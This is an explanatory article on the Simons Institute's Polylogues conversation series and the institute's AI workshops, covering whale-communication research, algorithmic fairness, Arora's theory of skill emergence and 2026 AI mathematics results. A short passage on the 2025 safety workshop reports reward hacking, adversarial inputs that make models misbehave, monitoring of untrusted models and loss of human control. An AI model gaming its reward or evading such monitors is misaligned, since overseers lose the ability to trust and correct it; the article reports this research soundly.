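# Polylogues, the Simons Institute's conversation series, and its discussions of AI

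## What Polylogues is and who takes part

Polylogues is a series of video conversations with researchers, made by the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The institute posts the episodes on its YouTube channel. The episodes whose length is known run from 27 to 48 minutes. Typically, someone who works in a field or writes about it interviews one or more of its specialists. Artificial intelligence is only one of the series' subjects, which also include quantum computing, cryptography, the fairness of algorithms and, in one episode, the use of machine learning to decode the signals of whales and plants.

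A polylogue is a conversation among several people. The name also looks like a pun on "polylog", theorists' term for a quantity that grows no faster than a fixed power of a logarithm. Such growth is very slow, which is usually desirable in a running time.

### The institute

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much of a resource, usually time, memory or communication, they need to do it. Its best-known open problem, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. This research needs little equipment, but an institute can help by bringing the right people into one building for long enough to work together. In 2012 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, gave Berkeley $60 million over ten years to do that.

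The founding director was Richard Karp, a Berkeley computer scientist. Interviewed for SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012), Karp said he expected about sixty scientists on site at any one time, including sixteen postdoctoral researchers. Only four people would be permanent. The rest would come for semester-long programs, held two at a time, starting in fall 2013 with one on discrete analysis and one on big data.

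Karp also wanted the field to engage with other sciences. "Nature seems to be computing in some sense," Karp told SIAM News, citing the immune system, protein folding and evolution. The university's initial list of big questions for the institute included how life on Earth diversified in only four billion years and how to improve models of climate change. P versus NP and other problems internal to the field remained on the agenda. This breadth helps explain why Polylogues' guests include biologists as well as cryptographers.

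By the summer of 2017, more than 1,000 visiting scientists had taken part in the semester programs, according to the Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* (2017). The institute has since added more formats. Kannan (2026), in *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, invited researchers to propose semester programs, year-long programs, shorter summer clusters or, for the first time, short intensive programs held during a semester. The institute also holds workshops, each with a few days of talks. Several Polylogues episodes grew out of a cluster or a workshop, with its organizers as the guests.

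The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser succeeded Karp on January 1, 2018, and has hosted more of the known Polylogues episodes than anyone else. She received the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work that includes the invention of zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

It is less certain who directs the institute at the end of 2026. UC Berkeley's job posting for the role, *Director and Full Professor*, offered an initial five-year term and a tenured professorship, and applications closed on November 11, 2024. The World Economic Forum's undated biography, *Shafi Goldwasser*, still lists Goldwasser as director, but it may be out of date. Sampath Kannan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, signed the April 2026 call for proposals as associate director.

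### Researchers who interview their colleagues

In the Simons Institute's *Summer Cluster in Quantum Computation* (2021), Umesh Vazirani, the institute's director for quantum computing, talks with Sandy Irani of UC Irvine, James Whitfield of Dartmouth College and Henry Yuen of Columbia University about the research cluster on quantum computation that the four of them organized that summer. The cluster was the institute's first indoor research activity in sixteen months.

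The conversation's four themes include quantum complexity theory, quantum algorithms and quantum chemistry. Quantum complexity theory is the study of which problems become easier, and which stay hard, for a computer that exploits quantum mechanics. Quantum algorithms are the step-by-step methods such a computer would run. Quantum chemistry is a likely use for them, because molecules obey quantum mechanics and all but the small ones are hard to simulate on ordinary computers.

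The remaining theme is quantum protocols and the nature of entanglement. A protocol is a set of rules by which separate parties exchange messages, and entanglement is a link between particles that makes measurements on them agree more closely than any classical explanation allows. In 2020, Yuen and four co-authors proved that a modest computer could query two all-powerful but untrusted machines that share entanglement and use their answers to verify that a given program will eventually stop. No computer working alone can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

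The Simons Institute says research grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation paid for the episode. It describes the production as an activity of its quantum computing research group.

Vazirani has also been a guest. In the Simons Institute's *Algorithmic Fairness and Quantum Computation*, Goldwasser interviews him about quantum computing and then interviews Cynthia Dwork and Guy Rothblum about algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define and guarantee fair treatment when software makes decisions about people. The two subjects have little in common, but they share an episode because they were the topics of the institute's first summer clusters.

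In the Simons Institute's *Multigroup Fairness*, Goldwasser has a single guest, Omer Reingold of Stanford University, who led a workshop at the institute in April 2023. Multigroup fairness requires an algorithm's predictions to be accurate within each of many overlapping groups of people, not only on average across everyone.

An interviewer like Vazirani or Goldwasser knows which problems are hard and can skip the basics. But the host and guests also share a stake in the event they are discussing. Episodes of this type are good evidence of what excites specialists about their subject, but probably less so of what its critics would say.

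### A science writer as host

Lakshmi Chandrasekaran, a freelance science writer in Chicago, hosted a 2025 conversation with the cryptographers Yael Tauman Kalai and Daniele Micciancio. Chandrasekaran had no cluster or workshop of their own to present, but has a PhD in mathematics from the New Jersey Institute of Technology and a master's degree in science journalism from Northwestern University. Chandrasekaran has written about the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and the search for a useful task that only a quantum computer can perform.

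The guests are known for different parts of cryptography. Kalai has worked on how a weak computer can check a long calculation done by a stronger, untrusted one. Micciancio studies lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers base new encryption schemes on them.

The institute hosts writers and journalists as science communicators in residence to explain its field to the public. It is uncertain whether Chandrasekaran recorded the episode in that role. Scientists can also take part in the scheme. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of popular books, gave the lecture *Outward-Facing Science* in the institute's science communicator series (Ellenberg, 2022). He discussed scientists' common complaint that the popular media present their work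 badly, and encouraged researchers to write for a broad audience themselves.

### The Foundations of Computing episodes

Three known episodes are named after their guests, Donald Knuth, Scott Aaronson and Tal Rabin, rather than after an event. The Simons Institute lists them under *foundations of computing*.

Knuth, of Stanford, wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume treatise on algorithms begun in the 1960s. Knuth also developed literate programming, in which the programmer writes a program as an essay, with source code set among passages of prose. The prose is meant for whoever has to repair the program later. In an interview unrelated to Polylogues, Quanta Magazine (2020) traced the idea to Knuth's interest in storytelling.

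Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, studies the limits of quantum computers and writes a long-running blog about theoretical computer science. Rabin is a cryptographer whose subjects include threshold cryptography, in which several computers each hold a share of one secret key. In a three-of-five scheme, any three of the five computers can sign a message together but two cannot, so a thief would have to break into three machines instead of one.

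### The known episodes

| Episode | Interviewer | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Fairness and Quantum Computation | Shafi Goldwasser | 41:27 | 2018 or later |
| Summer Cluster in Quantum Computation | Umesh Vazirani | 31:33 | 2021 |
| Decoding Nonhuman Communication | Shafi Goldwasser | 42:03 | 2021 or later |
| Foundations of Computing: Tal Rabin | not listed | 27:30 | about 2022 |
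| Foundations of Computing: Donald Knuth | not listed | 48:03 | by September 2024 |
| Foundations of Computing: Scott Aaronson | not listed | 45:35 | by September 2024 |
| Multigroup Fairness | Shafi Goldwasser | not listed | 2023 or later |
| Yael Tauman Kalai and Daniele Micciancio | Lakshmi Chandrasekaran | not listed | 2025 |

This list is incomplete because it draws mostly on other websites that copy or summarize individual videos, not on the institute's own index of the series, and those sites cover only some episodes. The absence of a subject from the table, whether AI or any other, is not evidence that the institute never made an episode about it.

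### Other recordings on the same channel

Polylogues is a small part of what the institute publishes. Between July 11 and July 14, 2022, the institute's channel gained at least 21 videos, nearly all of them research talks apart from Ellenberg's lecture. Ten went up on the first day, on subjects such as ancient DNA and the three-dimensional organization of the genome. A workshop talk usually has one speaker, who presents results to other specialists, and there is no host to ask what a term means or why a result matters.

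The institute's public lecture series, Theoretically Speaking, can be confused with Polylogues because it also has discussions among several people, but it has a live audience. Anyone may register, admission is free, and the organizers assume no special background. The Simons Institute's *Communicating Algorithmic Science to the Public* (2024), a panel held that March, brought Kannan together with three writers: Alex Bellos of *The Guardian*, Ananyo Bhattacharya of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Ben Brubaker of *Quanta Magazine*. They discussed how to explain algorithms to people who live with them every day and may know little of the science. The recording lasts 69 minutes, longer than any Polylogues episode of known length.

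Earlier evenings covered about as wide a range of subjects as Polylogues does. A partial Simons Institute schedule for 2020 and 2021 lists the biologist Uri Alon on the mathematics of aging, the computer scientist Michael Kearns on ethical algorithms, and a panel on *Coded Bias*, a documentary about bias in algorithms.

None of these videos has drawn a large audience. An index of YouTube videos recorded 3,401 views for the 2021 quantum episode of Polylogues, 464 for Ellenberg's lecture and 421 for the 2024 panel. These counts were probably taken at different times, so they are only loosely comparable.

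Goldwasser also hosts interviews outside Polylogues. The third episode of the Simons Institute's *Berkeley in the 80s* is a 38-minute conversation with Silvio Micali, who shared the 2012 Turing Award with Goldwasser. It covers Micali's route into computer science, the atmosphere at Berkeley, and technical subjects such as pseudorandomness, which involves producing numbers that no efficient test can tell from random ones. The format is similar to that of Polylogues, but the institute does not label the conversation as part of that series.

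Two of the workshop talks from July 14, 2022 had large language models in their titles. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit its examples. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017 that lets the network relate each piece of a text to the others. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made these models famous, came out four months after the talks.

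Arguments about such systems often depend on two other terms, alignment and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers disagree about which tasks should count.

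## What Polylogues episodes say about AI

No confirmed episode of Polylogues deals with large language models, alignment or the risks of AI. In *What can LLMs tell us about human linguistics?*, the science journalist Christoph Drösser (2025) interviews the Berkeley neuroscientist Steven Piantadosi about how language models affect theories of language, but does not present the interview as part of the series.

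Three known episodes deal with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Two are about algorithmic fairness, and one is about the signals of whales and plants.

### Whales and Project CETI

In August 2020 the Simons Institute held a workshop on decoding communication in nonhuman species. In the episode *Decoding Nonhuman Communication*, Shafi Goldwasser discusses the subject with Michael Bronstein of Imperial College London and Twitter, David Gruber of the City University of New York and Lilach Hadany of Tel Aviv University. The episode's premise is that other species' sounds have meanings and that machine learning can help people find them.

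Goldwasser, Bronstein and Gruber are all key participants in Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, so the host and two of the guests share an interest in its success. The project launched in April 2021 to study sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal and keep strong ties across generations. They communicate in patterned clicks, and different groups have different dialects. CETI combines field biology, robotics, linguistics and machine learning to collect and analyze these clicks in large numbers. The Audacious Project, a collaborative funding program at TED, supports the work.

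The Simons Institute episode starts with the story behind the workshop and the question of what language is, and ends with the difference between language and communication. Its published descriptions list these topics but don't give the guests' answers. Gašper Beguš, the Berkeley linguist who leads CETI's linguistics work, separately discussed what language is with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Gašper Beguš on Why Language Doesn’t Make Humans Special*. He said that nobody has a really good definition of language, and that it is more useful to ask which of its properties other species share.

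One such property is that people learn their language from others. A vervet monkey that grows up among another species still makes its own species' calls, so those calls are innate. Sperm whale calves babble, as human infants do, and Beguš takes this as evidence that the whales learn their clicks. Another is recursion, which means putting a phrase inside another of the same kind, as in "my neighbor's cousin's dentist". Nobody has clearly found recursion in wild animals.

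Beguš's argument also draws on large language models (LLMs). Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky held that children can learn grammar from so little speech only because humans have an inborn faculty for it. LLMs have no such faculty and still master complex grammar. Beguš concludes that a general ability to find patterns is enough, which leaves room for other intelligent animals to have something like language. The weak point in this argument is that an LLM trains on vastly more language than a child hears. Beguš concedes that LLMs show what a machine can learn but do not explain how humans learn.

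### From recordings to patterns

Good recordings are hard to get because sperm whales live in the open ocean and dive about two kilometers to hunt. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Understanding Animals* (2026), Beguš explained that the CETI team predicts where a whale will surface, then a drone flies there and places a tag with a microphone on the animal. A microphone on the whale gives the cleanest signal because seawater distorts sound as it travels. Underwater gliders also follow the whales.

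Researchers then split the recordings into units. Sperm whales exchange clicks in short groups called codas, which sound very different from the clicks they use to find their way and their prey by echo. The 1+1+3 coda, for example, has two separate clicks followed by three in quick succession. Biologists long treated codas as a kind of Morse code, in which only the number of clicks and the gaps between them mattered. In 2024 CETI researchers described a richer system, in which whales also vary a coda's overall speed, stretch or shorten it gradually over an exchange, and sometimes add an extra click. Any such division is partly a guess, and counting codas may miss the unit that matters to a whale if that unit is a single click or a whole exchange.

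Beguš used a neural network to look for patterns that people had overlooked. The Berkeley lab had developed this type of network to learn human speech from raw sound. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces sounds and another tries to tell them from real recordings, so the first gradually learns to imitate the recordings. Beguš's version must also encode information in the sounds it makes, because imitation alone doesn't communicate anything.

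After training the network on codas, Beguš examined its neurons, the small units of calculation inside it. Changing one neuron's value and checking how the output changes can reveal what that neuron controls. The results confirmed that the number and timing of clicks were important. They also suggested that the spectrum, the mix of frequencies within the clicks, was important, though researchers had largely ignored it.

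This was only a hint, and Beguš compares the network to a metal detector, which shows people where on a beach to dig but leaves the digging to them. The pattern became visible once the researchers removed the silences between clicks, which brought the codas closer to the pace of human speech. The codas then fell into two types, which Beguš calls the *a* and *i* vowels. Codas that had sounded like repetitions of a single 1+1+3 coda turned out to include both vowels. The same patterns recur across whales, in Dominica and elsewhere. People produce different vowels by vibrating their vocal folds and changing the shape of the mouth, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Sperm whales have phonic lips instead of vocal folds and, according to Beguš, change the shape of an air sac in the nose.

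The next task is to link the patterns to behavior. Beguš would start with the simplest observations, such as where the whales go, for how long and with whom, and which codas they exchange before they hunt or sleep. Some evidence suggests that they use certain vowels more in some situations. Such a correlation is easy to misread, because whales about to dive may also differ in their company or in how recently they ate. A better test is whether the codas improve predictions of behavior in new recordings once researchers account for those differences.

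CETI has also recorded a sperm whale giving birth, which Beguš says nobody had done before. Eleven females gathered to help deliver the calf and lift it up, and they vocalized heavily during the birth. Tens of pilot whales and hundreds of Fraser's dolphins also came. One birth is not enough to show which codas, if any, are related to births.

The evidence that codas express group identity is stronger. After about a minute of listening, Beguš can tell roughly which part of the ocean a whale comes from. CETI's Shane Gero and others found that whales exaggerate their dialects where different groups meet more often. Beguš compares this to the linguist William Labov's 1960s study of Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, where residents spoke more like islanders when they talked to outsiders.

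### Why a pattern is not yet a meaning

Little is certain about what the whales communicate beyond identity. When asked at the OpenAI event what concepts they express, Beguš said, "we just haven't decoded it yet." Interspecies Internet (2024), a group concerned with communication between species, similarly judged that nobody had yet found a rigorous way to translate animal communication.

A signal can be complex without standing for anything. A young songbird learns his song from his father and practices it, but the song may only show females that he is fit. Mounk compares the song to a peacock's tail, which is elaborate but presumably has no meaning. Beguš replies that sperm whales do not vocalize for mating, which rules out that explanation for them. But their two vowels could still reflect excitement or effort, much as a person's voice rises under stress. Even if whales choose between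 the vowels deliberately, that would not show that the vowels mean anything.

Establishing meaning usually takes an experiment. Irene Pepperberg, an animal cognition researcher, taught English words to a gray parrot named Alex. She could show Alex a plate of green balls and blue squares, ask how many green balls there were, and check the answer. In an experiment on wild vervet monkeys, published in 1980, researchers played recordings of alarm calls when no predator was near. The monkeys ran into trees at the leopard call and looked up at the eagle call, so the calls alone were enough to warn them.

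Such a test is harder to design for whales, because people do not know what a whale would need a call for. Whales never see a tree, and light fades so quickly in water that they probably know their surroundings mainly through sound. Beguš wants to listen for longer before trying to talk back. Even a working translator would not satisfy him, because it might be relying on context instead of the clicks, and a linguist would still want to know how the whales' system works.

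Researchers have not settled what would count as success, either. At a 2024 workshop, they tried to develop criteria for a possible XPrize, a large cash prize for communicating with another species. The agenda for a follow-up meeting in May 2026, the Santa Fe Institute's *Interspecies* (2026), still included what "decoding" means, how much data it requires and how to take context into account.

### Plants and sound

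Unlike the whale work, Hadany's research on plants uses controlled experiments. The Simons Institute credits Hadany and her collaborators with showing that plants respond to the sounds of pollinators. In a study published in 2019, they played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, and within three minutes the flowers produced sweeter nectar. The flowers also vibrated, which suggests that the bowl-shaped flower works as a kind of ear. Because the researchers chose which flowers to expose to the sound, they could conclude that it caused the change in nectar.

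At the time of the episode, Hadany's group was using machine learning to investigate whether plants also respond to sounds that other plants make. In 2023 the group reported that tomato and tobacco plants emit ultrasonic clicks when they are short of water or have a cut stem, and that a machine learning program could often distinguish the two conditions from the clicks. This does not show that other plants respond to the clicks. They may just come from air bubbles in the tubes that carry a plant's water, and a program can extract information from a sound even if no living thing uses it.

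### Fair predictions about people

The published summary of the Simons Institute's conversation with Cynthia Dwork and Guy Rothblum gives the topic, algorithmic fairness, but neither speaker's views. Dwork (2022) sets out the field's questions in a separate lecture, *Fairness, Justice, and … Algorithms?*: what it means for an algorithm to be fair, how to express that as mathematical conditions that can be checked, what makes algorithms unfair, and when fairness reduces accuracy.

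One possible condition is calibration. If a program gives many people a 20% risk of something, it should happen to about 20% of them. But a program can pass this test and still be wrong about large groups. Suppose a hospital's program gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication, and 200 of them have one. The program looks accurate, but if 500 of the patients are over 60 and 150 of those have the complication, the real rate is 30% among the older patients and 10% among the younger ones.

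In 2018 Rothblum, Omer Reingold and two colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. The collection can include any group that a reasonably fast program can pick out from the data, so nobody has to choose a short list of protected groups in advance. Multicalibration is one form of multigroup fairness, the subject of Reingold's Polylogues episode.

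That episode, part of the Simons Institute's work on algorithms, society and the law, also covers the validity of statistical judgment. A basic difficulty is that a patient has a particular operation only once and either has the complication or does not, so nobody can observe whether that patient's risk was really 20%. According to the abstract of a Simons Foundation lecture by Dwork, without a satisfactory account of such probabilities "we cannot even specify the goal of an ideal algorithm."

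In 2021 Dwork, Reingold, Rothblum and two colleagues proposed outcome indistinguishability as an answer. Their method simulates an outcome for each person by tossing a coin that lands heads with the predicted probability, then runs a set of tests on the real and simulated outcomes. The predictions pass if, for every test, the acceptance rates on the two differ by no more than some small number ε. The idea resembles pseudorandomness, which also depends on what tests can detect.

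The value of passing depends on how strong the tests are. Two programs can both pass a weak set of tests and still give the same patient different risk estimates, so the patient's treatment may depend on which program the hospital bought.

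## How the institute has debated large language models

The Simons Institute held a week-long workshop on large language models and transformers in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. A special year on the same subject opened in September 2024. The institute ran the second half of that year as a semester with IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium.

No known Polylogues episode belongs to any of these programs. The conversation with Yael Tauman Kalai and Daniele Micciancio dates from the same year as the semester, but that alone does not connect the two. Some of the same people were involved in both the series and the programs. Umesh Vazirani organized the 2023 workshop, and Shafi Goldwasser moderated one of its panels. Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, spoke there about watermarking, or hiding a signal in a model's text so that software can later recognize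 it.

### From a workshop to a special year

The workshop's program, which the technical blog Nuit Blanche (2023) reprinted, ranged from copyright law to robotics. Bob Carpenter, who gave a talk on human feedback, had never been to an event where the audience interrupted so much. Carpenter (2023) writes in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* that only one talk, by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, drew a standing-room crowd. Sutskever said he couldn't discuss anything related to LLMs, and spent the hour on the mathematical link between probability and compression.

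The special year began with a boot camp. In *On large language models and transformers* (2024), the Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli looked at the models from the standpoint of both fields. The IVADO semester had three workshops, on language and the brain in February 2025, on the future of language models around the start of April, and on safety in mid-April. According to IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers*, the semester aimed partly to find out whether scaling laws can help explain how complex skills emerge. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Sanjeev Arora had proposed an answer to the question about complex skills at the 2023 workshop.

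### Lee on GPT-4 and Choi on its limits

Yin Tat Lee of Microsoft Research opened the 2023 workshop with a talk on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper Lee and colleagues published that March. They argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could reasonably count as an early and still incomplete form of AGI because of the range of new and difficult tasks it could handle. With fairly simple prompts, it did tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, often about as well as people. They also reported that it did badly when it had to plan ahead.

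Lee's group studied GPT-4 as a black box that kept changing while they worked, which makes the findings hard to repeat. A collection of striking examples also shows what a model can do but not how often it succeeds. Carpenter came away thinking that the field needed much better evaluation methods.

Yejin Choi, then at the University of Washington, spoke next. Choi's talk, "Possible Impossibilities and Impossible Possibilities", was about whether transformers have fundamental limits and whether there are ways to improve models other than making them bigger. In slides for a related talk that year, Choi asked whether AGI could be achieved without a body, whether human feedback could ever make LLMs fully factual, and whether transformers could master compositionality, the ability to solve a problem by correctly combining solutions to its parts. The slides paired the prospect of GPT-5, 6 and 7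 with the physicist Philipp von Jolly's remark to Max Planck, around 1878, that almost everything in physics was already known.

Arithmetic was the workshop's most common example of failure. ChatGPT often got long multiplications wrong, though it could multiply single digits correctly. Part of the trouble was that it wrote answers from left to right. The first digit can depend on carries from every later column, so the model needs to do the whole calculation before it starts writing. Nayoung Lee, a PhD student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that small transformers learned arithmetic very well if they wrote the last digit first, so this particular weakness was not a fundamental limit.

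Choi argued more broadly that a model's abilities need not occur in the same combinations as a person's. The abstract of a later version of the talk, *Possible Impossibilities, Impossible Possibilities, and Paradoxes*, describes a "Generative AI Paradox" in which a model may be better at producing something than at understanding it. People usually find understanding easier, and can follow a good novel long before they can write one. Choi returned for the 2024 boot camp and recalled that the research community's reactions had been divisive. *The Enigma of LLMs* (Choi, 2024) argues that researchers know less about LLMs than some of them assume, and that the engineering of these models needs a science to go with it.

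### Arora's theory of combined skills

Training teaches an LLM only to predict the next word, yet larger models gain many abilities at roughly the same time. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tries to explain this without analyzing training, which is too complicated for current mathematics. Instead, it assumes a scaling law and works out what the law implies.

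The law they used gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or words and parts of words, in the training data. The 1.61 reflects the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the excess loss. It falls by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold, even though the total barely moves.

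Arora and Goyal connect excess loss to misunderstanding. In a classic example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. A model that gives each interpretation a 50% chance has one bit of excess loss on who feared violence. As excess loss falls, the model must make fewer mistakes of this kind.

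The next step is a graph with texts on one side and skills on the other. Lines connect each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it, such as resolving a pronoun or following "because". The theory assumes that each text is connected to a random set of skills. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them.

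A model that fails on 10% of texts may fail more often at some skills than at others, because its failures might all involve the same few skills. But the random links between texts and skills limit how far the failures can cluster. If each text needs 16 skills, the paper's main theorem implies that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of 25% or less. For a fifth of the skills to do worse, half of all the links from the failed texts would have to lead to them, which almost certainly doesn't happen in a large random graph, whichever texts the model fails on. The guarantee gets stronger as texts need more skills, and with two per text the method gives nothing useful. The theory therefore predicts that complex writing teaches a model more than simple writing does, if the same scaling law holds for both.

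The theorem also covers combinations of skills. Making the model ten times larger cuts its failure rate from 10% of texts to 5%. If the texts are then joined at random in pairs, the larger model fails on about 10% of the pairs, because it fails on a pair whenever it fails on either text. This matches the smaller model's failure rate on single texts, so the theorem gives combinations of two skills the same guarantee that single skills had in the smaller model. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

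### Has the model seen the combination before?

Arora and Goyal meant this result to counter the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine language they have seen, without reference to meaning. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender. If a model is good at most combinations of skills and its training text contained few of them, it must have learned to combine skills for itself.

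There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from 1,000. (Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) gives a trillion, but it counts each ordering of the same four skills separately.) If each 100-token passage showed one combination, a training set of 10 billion tokens, roughly the size used for GPT-2-style models, would cover at most a quarter of one percent of the combinations.

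For later models, the count alone is not enough. Arora (2023), in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, assumed that GPT-4's training set had about 10 trillion tokens. That would make 100 billion passages, more than two for each set of four skills. The argument then works only with larger combinations or further constraints. Arora and Goyal's example uses 10,000 skills in sets of eight, which gives about 2.5 × 10^27 sets, far more than any training text could contain.

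In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) added a topic as the further constraint. In their test, a model gets a few skills, picked at random from a list of 101, and one of 100 uncommon topics, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. In one case GPT-4 had to write three sentences about dueling that included a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. It used all four skills but wrote four sentences, then fixed the length when asked to check. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to do a four-skill task.

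Most models struggled to combine even three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from the list. Each topic word makes up about one in a million words of ordinary text, so it would appear about 10 million times in 10 trillion words. Even if every appearance came with a different set of five skills, the text would cover only about one set in eight for that topic. Yu and colleagues made a more detailed estimate and concluded that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination that was not in its training data.

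The grading is more open to doubt. GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as those of other models, and people spot-checked the grades. Arora told Quanta Magazine that this was fair because the model doesn't remember writing its answers. But a model that misunderstands a statistical syllogism can make the same mistake when it writes and when it grades, even without that memory. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was still persuaded, and called the test the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4 was more than a parrot. Bender declined to comment, citing a lack of time.

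### Objections to the theory

At the workshop, the audience complained that Arora never defined a skill, and Carpenter described "a frenzy of interruptions". The proof doesn't need a definition because it counts a wrong answer against every skill the text requires, even if only one caused the error, which makes the guarantee conservative. But without a list of skills, nobody can draw the graph for real text and check whether it looks random.

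It probably doesn't look fully random, which seems to me the more serious problem.

Legal writing and recipes each use certain skills together repeatedly. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science or news, but assume that skills mix at random within each cluster. If real skills occur in fixed groups, failures can be concentrated in a few skills, and the theorem no longer rules that out. The theorem also covers only text of the kind the model trained on.

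Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, object that Arora and Goyal's theory assumes the scaling law instead of explaining it. The theory also predicts only gradual improvement, without sudden jumps or plateaus. In their alternative, a model learns concepts from texts and then builds skills out of concepts, with advanced skills depending on basic ones. Two skills become linked once they have occurred together often enough. As training data grows, the links suddenly join most skills into one network, and the model can then combine nearly any of them. Plateaus appear when a task needs skills from several levels, because each level connects at a different size. Arora and Goyal would not consider gradual improvement a flaw in their theory, since they regard "slow emergence" as the more accurate description of most tasks.

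### Sessions on safety and alignment

Alignment was on the program from the start. In 2023 Christopher Manning of Stanford explained how OpenAI uses people's rankings of answers to make ChatGPT helpful, harmless and truthful, and suggested a simpler method. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether aligned models stay aligned when someone designs an input to make them misbehave. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center spoke about how to formalize explanations of a network's behavior.

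The April 2025 workshop dealt with safety alone. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop's flavor as "futuristic". The organizers wanted to know how a superintelligent model, one far more capable than people, could remain safe. One theme was the contrast between Bayesian and reinforcement learning approaches. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, but the system may earn the reward in ways its designers never intended. A Bayesian system considers several explanations of its evidence and weighs them by probability, so it can refrain from acting when a plausible explanation predicts harm.

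Other speakers assumed that a model might not be trustworthy. Ethan Perez of Anthropic discussed using monitors to control such models. Georgios Piliouras of the Singapore University of Technology and Design spoke on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The hope is that spotting a flaw in an argument is easier than finding the right answer alone. Debate resembles interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, spoke on what cryptography can teach AI safety. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether such oversight could ever yield a mathematical guarantee. Any such guarantee would cover only the harms included in its definitions.

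Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the organizers, gave the week's public lecture. According to IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he discussed how current training methods lead to dangers ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. His proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it.

### The 2025 panel and the results of 2026

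Two weeks earlier, on April 2, the institute had held a public panel on AGI. Anil Ananthaswamy, its science communicator in residence, moderated the discussion with Dileep George of Google DeepMind, Azalia Mirhoseini of Stanford and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Meta. The Simons Institute's *The Move Toward AGI* (2025) lists the panel's questions: why LLMs had surprised even researchers, whether LLMs are sufficient for AGI and, if not, what is missing. It doesn't give the panelists' answers. The panel was part of that week's workshop, which started from a similar question. According to IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*, scaling transformers on huge amounts of fixed data had worked so well that researchers were asking what came next.

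Eighteen months later, AI was solving central problems in the institute's own field. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlighted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. Another result showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A third was a faster way to multiply square matrices (tables of numbers). For matrices with n rows, the school method takes about n^3 steps, the best earlier method took about n^2.37, and OpenAI's takes n^2.25. On November 24 the company proved that no method can have a smaller exponent, which astonished Aaronson more. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than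 settling P versus NP, which remains open.

OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on October 26. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) noted that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and now lack that support. The refutation will not speed up computation in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

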